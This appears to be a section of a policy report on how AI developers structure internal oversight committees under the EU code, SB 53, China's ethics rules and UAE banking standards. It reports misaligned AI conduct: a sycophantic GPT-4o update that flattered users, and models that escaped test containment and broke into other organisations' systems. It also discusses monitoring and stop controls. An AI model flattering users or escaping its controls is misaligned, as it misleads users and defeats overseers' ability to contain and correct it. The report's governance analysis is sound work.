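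Several questions in version 2.0 combine tick boxes with free text. A tick shows that an organisation reports a practice, while the text should show how the practice works. Ticks make answers easier to count, but a tick for an oversight body has the same weakness as the index's single point, because it can represent a committee that meets every fortnight or an occasional conversation. A reader should look in the free text for the body's name, members and scope. However, a developer can fill in the text without describing such a body. In its Hiroshima submission, for example, AI21 answers on governance by emphasising transparency and outside contacts, and mentions no internal reviewer.

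Rendtorff-Smith and colleagues present the submissions as evidence of how organisations put governance commitments into practice, which is a little generous because each organisation writes its own report. The submissions are better evidence of what companies are prepared to state publicly, which is still useful because a later report may contradict an earlier one. The OECD will use reports it receives by January 15, 2027, in a fuller analysis. Comparisons of its totals with those for 2025 should allow for the new format and the different mix of participants.

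Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, published draft disclosure recommendations in 2026 and was still collecting feedback on them in late September. They are meant to help companies decide what to say about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) explain the thinking behind them in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it, so both have an interest in the project.

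They start from materiality, the financial reporting principle that a company must disclose anything whose omission could reasonably influence its readers' decisions. One of their examples of material information is who in management and on the board is ultimately responsible for managing risk, and how the company structures accountability. This is more specific than anything in SB 53, because a proper answer has to name a role at each level. They also argue that such high-level information is often more useful than lists of programmes and practices. That is probably right for an investor, but someone judging an oversight body also needs the lower-level facts, since a director can be formally responsible for risk and still see a model only after its release.

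The draft recommendations call for consistent reporting on a regular schedule, which would make changes in a company's governance easier to spot. The state laws only partly address this problem. If a company answered the same question about its board every year, readers wouldn't have to compare two long frameworks line by line. Because the recommendations are a draft, a company that claims to follow them should say which version it used.

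**The Seoul commitments.** Signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments agree to develop and keep reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks, and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out their other commitments. Assigning roles goes beyond describing governance, but a company could meet that commitment by making one employee responsible. In a separate clause, signatories promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out these commitments, except where the information would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive details out of proportion to the public benefit. A signatory that has published nothing about who is responsible for safety decisions should therefore be able to explain which exception applies.

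### The White House accord

In the most recent voluntary agreement, signed at the White House on September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies agreed to an accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes four layers of protection for frontier models: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation.

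On paper this asks for more than California's SB 53, which a company can satisfy without involving its board. The layers also resemble the three lines of corporate risk management, with independent auditors checking what management tells the directors. But the obligation is moral and carries no penalty, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

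"Board oversight" is also a loose term, which could mean that directors approve each release or that they hear a summary once a year. A signatory could clarify it by writing its version of the four layers into the framework it publishes under SB 53, naming the board committee and the decisions that go to it. California could then fine the company for not following what it wrote. If a signatory praises the accord but leaves board oversight out of its framework, no state can enforce its promise of board oversight.

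## Meeting rules that assign oversight duties or require a committee

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let developers choose their own oversight arrangements, as long as they describe them truthfully. Other rules prescribe part of the structure. The EU's code of practice lists four responsibilities that developers must assign and suggests a board committee for one of them. China requires ethics committees for some AI research, and the central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires banks to have a committee that oversees their models.

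### How the EU code relates to the AI Act

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The rules on oversight are in the code's safety and security chapter, which applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models on the EU market.

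The act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations can therefore fall outside SB 53 but under the EU's rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text and a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations, and warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the threshold. They urged the Commission to update it, so a company near the threshold should check the current figure.

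If a company signs the code, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the company adheres to it. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the act and show that it does in some other adequate way.

### The four responsibilities

Signatories promise in Commitment 8 of the chapter to define who is responsible for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". Measure 8.1 separates four responsibilities and describes a way to assign them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, will presume that assigning them this way is sufficient.

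| Responsibility | What it involves | Suggested holder | Easier version for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or a suitable independent council or board | One director |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research | None given |
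| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking on them and conducting risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development | One person in executive management |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an internal audit function or equivalent behind them | The board reviews the processes periodically |

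These are the three lines of corporate risk management, with the board above them. The owners are the first line, the risk officer is the second and the auditor is the third.

A signatory must assign all four responsibilities, but it does not have to create a board committee. The arrangement that qualifies for the presumption includes either a committee of directors or an independent council. A company can organise itself differently if the result suits its structure and complexity, but it would then have to persuade the AI Office that its arrangement is adequate.

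In the hypothetical two-person arrangement that might satisfy SB 53, the head of research decides on release and the head of security checks that staff follow the framework. Under the EU code, the head of research is a natural owner and the head of security could do the supporting and monitoring, but nobody oversees the two of them or reports to the directors on whether the process works. The company would lose the presumption, and it would probably fail the basic requirement too, because two of the four responsibilities have no holder.

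OpenAI, a real signatory, may also have gaps, since SaferAI gave its safety framework no credit for an executive risk officer or internal audit. OpenAI may have assigned those responsibilities elsewhere, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* is the first place to look.

The suggested board committee oversees "processes and measures", a role that is broader and less direct than reviewing each model. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The chapter lets the company choose who determines this. A board committee could therefore fulfil its role by checking once a year that the process is sound, without considering any particular launch.

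### Resources and independence

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, access to information and computing power to these people, in amounts that suit the risks. Governance rules don't usually mention computing power, but including it is sensible. Testing a large model takes a lot of it, and a risk team that has to borrow it from the research team can't easily run a test that the research team would prefer to skip. Access to information is just as important for directors.

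The strictest provision on independence bars the executive who supports and monitors risk management from also running research or product development. But this is only part of the presumed arrangement, so a company could choose another structure and defend its choice.

Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of indicators. One is that staff who assess risk are independent enough to do it without bias. Others are that employees can challenge decisions, that anonymous surveys show they are comfortable raising concerns, and that the company doesn't retaliate against people who take evidence to the authorities. These are indicators, so a company doesn't have to show all of them. The survey is useful for anyone setting up an oversight body, because directors can compare its results from year to year.

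A company drafting its own version could start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the EU code and, like the code, covers responsibilities first, then resources, then culture.

### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

Most of the useful information goes to the AI Office in confidence. A signatory gives it two documents.

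- **The framework** is the company's general policy. It must include a description of how the company has allocated responsibility for systemic risk. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of the company's final approval, and the same applies to updates.
- **The model report** covers a particular model and is due by the time the model goes on the market. It must explain why the risks are acceptable and how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The company can redact it only where national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but an interim version containing the reasons for proceeding can't.

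The company's account of how it decided is better evidence about an oversight body than anything the Foundation Model Transparency Index asks for, because it concerns a real decision about a named model. A regulator who reads several of these reports can see whether the accounts of decisions ever mention the committee described in the framework.

Signatories must also assess their own frameworks at least once a year and record any failure to follow them, with the reasons. This is close to the reporting of failed reviews that Kolt and colleagues proposed. The measures on notifying the AI Office cover frameworks and model reports but don't mention these assessments, so the AI Office may have to ask for the record of failures. Signatories keep track of their key decisions on risk so that they can answer such requests.

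The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, a company publishes summaries of its framework and model reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. The published summary of a model report has to describe test results and safeguards at a high level, but the measure doesn't require it to identify who made the decision. A signatory could send the AI Office a full account of its safety committee and publish nothing about it, unless a law such as SB 53 requires it to.

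### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission lists 21 that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that matters for oversight. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. The Commission adds names as it confirms signatures, so the list may have changed.

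Mistral and xAI both scored 0 for an oversight mechanism in the 2025 transparency index. By signing this chapter, however, each committed to assigning the four responsibilities and describing them to the AI Office for any model with systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore know a good deal about oversight at both companies, even though the index team found nothing. Meta also scored 0, but it has made no such commitment.

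### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model to test it, require safeguards, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the ceiling would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

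The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with companies as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers in reserve. Staffing may also limit what the office can do. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit.

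The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

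Attention has since turned to incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month.

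None of these published accounts mentions a question about committees. But anyone investigating why an agent escaped would naturally ask who was responsible for the risk and who was supposed to be checking. Commitment 8 requires a company to settle both in advance.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubt about whether the act legally covers models that escape from a testing environment. The code's signatories recognise that they should manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release. If the act does not apply before release, the Commission could have trouble enforcing this part of the code, and an oversight body's work on unreleased models would depend more on the company's goodwill.

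### China's ethics committees

China has two sets of rules, and the newer one builds on the older. The older set, from 2023, covers science and technology in general. According to ETO's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, organisations working in fields such as life sciences, medicine and AI "shall" establish an ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. Other organisations that need ethics reviews "may" establish one.

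The second set is specifically about AI. Ten government departments adopted it on March 20, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*, and it took effect when they issued it in early April. It applies to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* has a full unofficial translation.

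Ethics review is compulsory for work within the scope of the rules, but an in-house committee is only one of two ways to get it. Article 12 requires organisations with no committee, or with one that isn't up to the job, to send their work to an outside ethics service centre arranged by local authorities or ministries. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, which translates an earlier draft, sums up the requirement as a duty to "set up or outsource" a committee. Geopolitechs' commentary describes the committee as compulsory for every company, university and research institute that develops AI. Article 9 of the text it translates does use "shall", but it refers back to the 2023 article that limits the duty to sensitive research.

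The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The company must supply staff, offices and funding, and take effective steps to let the committee work independently. At least five members must attend a full review meeting, with the different kinds of expertise represented. The committee can invite non-voting outside advisers who have no direct interest in the project. The remaining rules on membership and the committee's charter are in Articles 5 to 8 of the 2023 measures.

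The project leader has to submit a plan to the committee that covers the research objectives, how the algorithm works, where the data comes from, how the team will test the system and who is likely to use it. The leader also submits an assessment of the ethical risks and an emergency plan. The committee then considers human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy.

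Under the Chinese rules, the committee's fairness review asks whether the training data selection criteria and algorithm design are reasonable. Under controllability, the committee considers whether the system will hold up in extreme situations, whether users can intervene, and whether the team has plans for monitoring and emergencies. It also asks whether the research objectives serve human well-being. The rules cover all three of the transparency index's examples of core issues (objectives, data and risk mitigation). None of the seven companies that earned the index's point mentioned data usage in its answer.

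"Ethics" also has a political meaning in these rules. According to CSET, the draft is meant to confirm that technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A foreign company could copy the list of subjects for its own charter, but it should decide separately what its committee is meant to protect.

The committee normally has 30 days to approve a project, approve it with changes or reject it. Project leaders have three working days to appeal. The committee usually reviews approved work again at least every 12 months, and it can suspend or end the work if the risks have changed. For low-risk projects and minor changes, two members can do a simplified review, but the case goes to a full meeting if there is any doubt or disagreement. Under the written rules, the committee can block research plans as well as finished products.

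### Which Chinese cases go to outside experts

Three kinds of AI work need a second review by experts whom the authorities organise:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

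The company's committee reviews the project first. The company then applies to the provincial authorities, or to a central ministry if it is a centrally owned enterprise. Within 30 days, an expert group checks whether the committee's opinion was reasonable and followed the rules, and the committee makes its final decision based on the experts' findings. In most cases, follow-up reviews take place at least every six months. A service centre may carry out the first review or the second for a given project, but not both.

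A general-purpose chatbot could easily fall into the second category, since it can influence what people think. But Article 26 waives the expert review where another approval or registration process, such as the one for generative AI services, already includes ethical requirements. Many of the best-known Chinese chatbots may therefore not need the review.

The findings go to the government. Companies register their committees and high-risk projects on a national platform and submit annual reports, but the measures don't require them to publish any of this. This helps interpret the transparency index's zeros for Alibaba and DeepSeek, if those unofficial scores are right. Both companies probably have a committee or use a service centre for sensitive work, because the rules call for one, but the requirement doesn't prove that they do. The measures set no penalties of their own and rely on existing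 laws on cybersecurity, data and scientific research.

It is too early to know how strictly officials will apply the rules. The industry ministry launched a pilot programme on May 9, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched pilot programme for ethics review*.

South Korea's AI Basic Act appears to allow organisations to set up ethics committees without requiring them to. A company that the act covers should confirm this in the current Korean text, because the answer depends on whether the wording means "may" or "shall".

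### A stricter rule from banking

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses, and a bad model can be very expensive. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) requires each institution under its model standards to have a Model Oversight Committee, separate from its existing risk committees. The committee covers every model in the bank and meets at least once a quarter. Most of its members must come from outside the business lines that earn money by using the models, and they need enough technical knowledge to contribute to the decisions.

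The standards list the committee's minimum duties:

- propose how much model risk the bank should accept, for the board to approve
- ensure that the bank manages that risk properly
- escalate decisions when necessary
- oversee the objective and strategy of each model
- approve the development of new models
- request new models when the bank needs them
- approve important modelling decisions throughout a model's life
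- review the results of independent validation and decide what happens to the model next

"Modelling decisions" include the choice of data, so this committee, like the Chinese ones, covers objectives, data and risk. A team also needs its approval before development starts. Few of the oversight bodies that AI developers have described step in that early. IBM's board, which reviews proposed features, comes closest.

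If the business side and the risk side can't agree, senior management, not the committee, decides. It must give a clear rationale and be accountable for the result. The board approves decisions with material consequences. According to CBUAE's *Model Governance*, the bank's internal auditors assess whether the whole system works but don't validate individual models, so they never have to judge their own work.

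The rule on membership is easy to apply to an AI developer if research and product teams count as the business lines. A committee of the heads of research, security, legal and policy would pass because three of its four members come from outside those teams. G42's risk committee also seems to pass, judging by its members' titles. Even a conscientious group of research leads who meet before each launch would fail.

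The comparison with banks is imperfect because an AI developer's models are its main product, while a bank mostly uses models to run its business. Blocking a model may cost the developer most of a year's revenue, so its committee would face more pressure than a bank's. Banks can also test a loan model against years of repayments, but developers have no such record for testing whether a model might help someone make a weapon.

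### Should a rule prescribe a committee or only an outcome?

An outcome rule sets a result the company must achieve, such as an acceptable level of risk, and lets the company decide how to organise itself, whereas a structural rule specifies who must be involved.

The main advantage of a structural rule is that outsiders can check compliance. A regulator with 36 evaluators can find out in an afternoon whether a committee exists, who sits on it and when it last met. Judging whether a frontier model's risks are acceptable takes far longer, and experts may disagree on the answer. Waiting for harm is a poor test when the harm is rare and severe, because a reckless company can go years without an accident.

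Structure would also be an easy improvement if Stelling and colleagues are right that the practices companies lack are mostly well known already. A company under commercial pressure may never adopt them unless a rule requires it to.

But a company can appoint a committee, hold the meetings and ignore the advice. It can also announce a plan without consulting the committee, as Axon did. A compulsory committee might even make matters worse if other teams take less care because they expect it to catch their mistakes. Schuett and colleagues noted this danger for ethics boards in general.

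Committees also take time. Under the Chinese measures, a first review and an expert review can each take 30 days. The 60-day total is more than half of the roughly 110 days that Gomez and colleagues cite as the typical gap between major AI releases. The delay would be hardest on small companies, which is why the EU code lets a single director do the committee's job and China offers service centres.

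Supporters of outcome rules can also argue that nobody yet knows the best way to govern this technology. The EU chapter recognises that a company might achieve equal or better safety by other, more efficient means, and says such methods are worth considering for wider use. A detailed rule about committees could hold companies to a design from banking that turns out to suit AI badly.

Outcome rules also have a weakness. At present, the company itself usually judges whether it has achieved the outcome. The EU code, for example, bans signatories from proceeding with unacceptable risks, but each signatory writes the criteria and decides whether its own model meets them. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, says that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Until the EU can do that, how well an outcome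 rule works depends on who inside the company makes the judgement.

The EU's compromise is therefore reasonable for the largest developers, because it offers a standard structure but lets a company use another if it can defend the choice. Its biggest fault is that the public can't see which companies took which option. A rule could also specify, as the UAE standards do, a majority from outside the business lines, approval before development begins, and a clear rationale whenever management settles a dispute. Each is easy to check and harder to satisfy in name only than a bare requirement to have a committee. But neither the Chinese nor the EU rules have been in force long enough to show whether required structures make AI models safer, so the case for requiring them still rests on reasoning and on experience in other industries.

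### The instruments compared

"Binding" in the table refers to the instrument itself. A company that breaks the EU code may still be breaking the AI Act, which is binding.

| Instrument | Binding? | Formal body required? | Matters named | Public or confidential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | No, but it is a recognised way to comply with a binding act | No; a board committee or independent body is part of the presumed way to comply | Assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, serious incidents | Full documents to the AI Office; public summaries where necessary |
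| China's 2023 ethics measures | Yes | Yes, for AI research in ethically sensitive areas | Ethical risks of research | Registration and reports to the state |
| China's 2026 AI ethics measures | Yes | Yes, or an outside service centre does the review | Objectives, training data, algorithm design, risk control, transparency, accountability, privacy | Registration and annual reports to the state |
| UAE central bank's model standards | Yes, for the institutions they cover | Yes, with most members from outside the business lines | Objectives, data, development, validation, model risk | Reports to senior management and the board |
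| SB 53 and the RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | No | Review before release or extensive internal use, internal governance, catastrophic risk | Public framework; confidential summaries of risk from internal use |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | No | No | Organisational governance and incident management, among seven themes | Public reports |
| Seoul commitments | No | No, but signatories assign roles and resources | Accountability and governance for frontier safety | Public, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets |

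## Deciding which matters the body should review

The Chinese measures and the UAE banking standards list what a committee must review, but most AI developers can choose their own list. A sensible way to draw one up is to follow a model from the first plan to the latest update and ask, at each decision, what the company could still change. The table applies this method to nine matters in the order they usually arise. No law or index prescribes all nine.

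| Matter | Paper the body should see | Question it answers | When a review comes too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and intended behaviour | A description of how the model should behave, and the list of what training will reward | Will training reward what the company wants? | After training, when a correction means more training |
| Data | A register of sources, rights and users' data | May the company use this data in this way, and do the people concerned know? | After the model has learned from it |
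| Decision to train | A training plan with expected capabilities, safeguards and stopping conditions | Can the company contain what this run may produce? | After the run has produced it |
| Dangerous capabilities | Test results, with the methods and their limits | What harm could the model do or help someone do? | After people who could misuse it have access |
| Risk mitigations | Evidence from attempts to defeat the safeguards | How much risk remains? | After users can reach the capability |
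| Security | A list of who can reach the weights, and results of attempts to break containment | Could someone steal the model, or could it get out? | After a theft or an escape |
| Internal deployment | A list of the systems the model can reach, alignment tests and a monitoring plan | Is the model safe to use outside a sandbox? | After it has acted on the company's systems |
| Release | Results for the finished model, unresolved objections and a plan for withdrawal | Should the company release this version? | At publication, if the weights are public |
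| Later changes | A comparison of the old and new versions | Does the earlier approval still hold? | After the update has reached everyone |

NIST's playbook has a similar list of things to document for an AI system, including the business justification, the training data, test results and plans for managing changes. It also includes the alternatives the company evaluated, which are worth asking for because a committee that sees only one option can do little except accept or reject it. NIST is updating the framework behind the playbook, so anyone who copies the list should look for a newer version.

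### Two senses of "model objectives"

"Model objectives" can mean what the company wants the model to do, or what the training mathematically rewards. A remit should cover both, because they can differ without anyone intending it.

A company can write down the intended behaviour in ordinary language. OpenAI does this in its public Model Spec, which, among other things, discourages sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them to please them).

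The training objective is a number, the score that reinforcement learning pushes the model to raise. It can combine several reward signals, each of which rates a different quality of the response. A simple version of the total score is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is that signal's weight. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the things the company considers when it chooses signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them.

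A change of weights can change behaviour even if the description of intended behaviour stays the same. In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion of a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the company's main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.68 to 0.62. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60. The flattering answer comes out ahead once user ratings have more than 37.5% of the weight.

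Committee members need to see the two documents side by side, with any new signal marked, and to ask the researchers what else that signal might reward. They can do this without following the mathematics in detail.

### How a sycophantic model passed its review

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives along with a user's messages. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

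The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the reviewers had four kinds of evidence:

- Automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
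- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so they were poorly suited to finding flattery.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company therefore had to choose between good test results and a few people's impressions. It launched because the signals from trial users were positive, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

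The user trial deserved less weight than it got. It measured whether people liked the model, and the fault in question was sycophancy. A sycophantic model could be expected to do well in such a trial, so the result was no evidence that the testers were wrong.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, OpenAI promised better training, more testing by users and wider evaluations. In the longer account, it also changed what could stop a launch. It had mostly used tests for hallucination (confidently stating things that are false) and deception to track progress, but said it would now formally treat both as launch-blocking, along with reliability and personality. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when user trials looked good, and began adding tests for sycophancy to the launch process.

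This account comes from the company itself and omits facts that matter to anyone designing a committee. The company writes that "we decided to launch" but doesn't say who decided or how many testers had doubts. A committee with the same evidence might have made the same mistake. A wider remit would at least have given it an earlier chance to avoid it, when researchers proposed rewarding the model for high ratings. But each change looked good separately, so a committee that reviewed them one at a time might have approved them all. The release paper therefore needs results for the combined model.

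Letting testers' impressions block a launch also has a drawback, because an experienced tester can find something slightly off in almost any model. A reasonable compromise is to let any tester attach an objection to the release paper and require the launch team to answer it in writing. The committee can then judge whether the team has dealt with the objection or only cited a better average score.

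### Data, including what users provide

The thumbs-up ratings were also data from users, so a committee that reviewed new uses of data would have had reason to examine the change even if nobody had seen it as a change to the model's objectives.

The index's phrase "data usage" is ambiguous, so a remit should say that it covers both training data and the company's other uses of customers' information. For each source, the paper should state where the data came from, what right the company has to use it, whether any of it is sensitive, and which stage of training will use it. For users' data, it should also include the notice users received and explain how they can refuse. NIST recommends aligning AI policies with the company's broader rules on data, particularly for sensitive or otherwise risky data, so the committee can often use a register that the privacy team already keeps.

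Internal review matters here because outsiders may learn very little. In Stanford CRFM's report, OpenAI says it trained o3 and o4-mini partly on information that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated. But it scored 0 for identifying which products supplied users' data and 0 for explaining how it informed those users. OpenAI is clearer with business customers, saying it does not train on their data by default.

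The body has to review a new use of users' data before the company starts it, because a notice sent afterwards gives people no real choice. For other data, the last good time for review is just before training. The company can delete its copy of a dataset later, but the trained model will already have learned from it, and reliably removing that influence may require retraining.

### The decision to train

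Before a large training run, a company can respond to a concern by revising a plan, whereas responding afterwards may waste months of computing time. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) makes this argument for doing risk management work before the final training run, which it considers feasible. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* also includes being prepared to pause development, as well as deployment, if the promised safeguards are not in place.

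The training plan has to rely on forecasts, because nobody can test a model before it exists. The committee can ask what the previous model could do, how much more computing power the new run will use, and which early results would make the team stop. It should set dates or capability levels for further reviews, since a forecast may prove wrong during training.

OpenAI's proposal for safety cases follows the same logic. A safety case begins with a claim, for example that a model in training cannot reach the internet, then breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which a model was misaligned. The company wants structured documentation before a developer continues a run, so a single approval at the start would not be enough.

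OpenAI accepts that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Evidence gathered on an earlier model may therefore not apply to a newer one. A committee should ask which claim in the safety case has the weakest support, and what result would disprove it.

A company can act on such a review even at great expense. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

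### Capabilities, mitigations and security

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives two reports before a deployment decision. The Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a risk threshold, and the Safeguards Report describes how the safeguards are designed and how the company verified that they work. OpenAI says the group uses both to assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and then advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

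Other developers could usefully copy this separation. A combined paper can easily describe a model as "safe with safeguards" without making clear how dangerous it would be if the safeguards failed. With two papers, members can see how much of the conclusion depends on a filter that someone may learn to get around.

For the most capable models, the committee needs both papers well before release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development at that level, so a committee that first saw the results shortly before launch would be late by the company's own rules. OpenAI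 says it runs capability tests during development as well as before deployment, so a committee could review results earlier.

Security needs its own paper because safeguards on a public service don't stop someone who has stolen the model's weights. The paper should also cover containment. In July 2026, a model got past the controls around an internal OpenAI test and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞, so a committee that reviewed only releases would not have reviewed it.

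### OpenAI's reviews between stages

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, OpenAI set out a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞's account gives these details:

| Move | What becomes riskier | What OpenAI examines beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| From research to staff use | The model leaves the sandbox and can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure | Alignment, how easy the model is to monitor, and filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
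| From staff use to public release | Far more people use the model for more purposes, and some of them want to cause harm | Further alignment and safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards, alerts from the period of staff use, and outside tests for the most capable models |

The stages need different papers because they rely on different safeguards. During research, OpenAI depends mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for real work, safety depends less on containment and more on the model's own behaviour. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before giving the model to more staff.

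A model that passes its tests may still fail in use, though. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed, and that the company paused access while it improved the safeguards. An approval for staff use should therefore set a maximum number of users and an expiry date, and require another review before the company raises the limit or extends the date.

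The published arrangement also leaves open whether the Safety Advisory Group will review every move. According to 日本時事新聞, the group *may* check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. A developer that copies the stages should name the body that conducts each review.

Some decisions are too urgent to wait for a committee. On September 20, 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system took up to 15 minutes to detect that a research model had gained limited internet access. A person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The committee's role is to approve in advance who may give that order and on what evidence, and to read the incident report afterwards.

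Internal deployment also includes using one model to help build the next. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to disclose this use. An internal committee should have this information whether or not the plan becomes law, because a model that writes training code or grades test results can affect the evidence the committee later sees about the next model.

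### Release and later changes

The committee should already know most of the facts by the time of release. The release paper can then focus on what has changed since the last review, which objections remain and how the company would withdraw the model. Withdrawal is impossible once the weights are public, and it takes time even on a company's own servers. The return to the old GPT-4o took 24 hours, and OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025.

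Updates are harder to schedule for committee review. In less than a year, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT, each often combining many small adjustments. It expected the April update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Afterwards, it concluded that there was no such thing as a "small" launch and promised to explain the known limitations of incremental updates as well as major ones.

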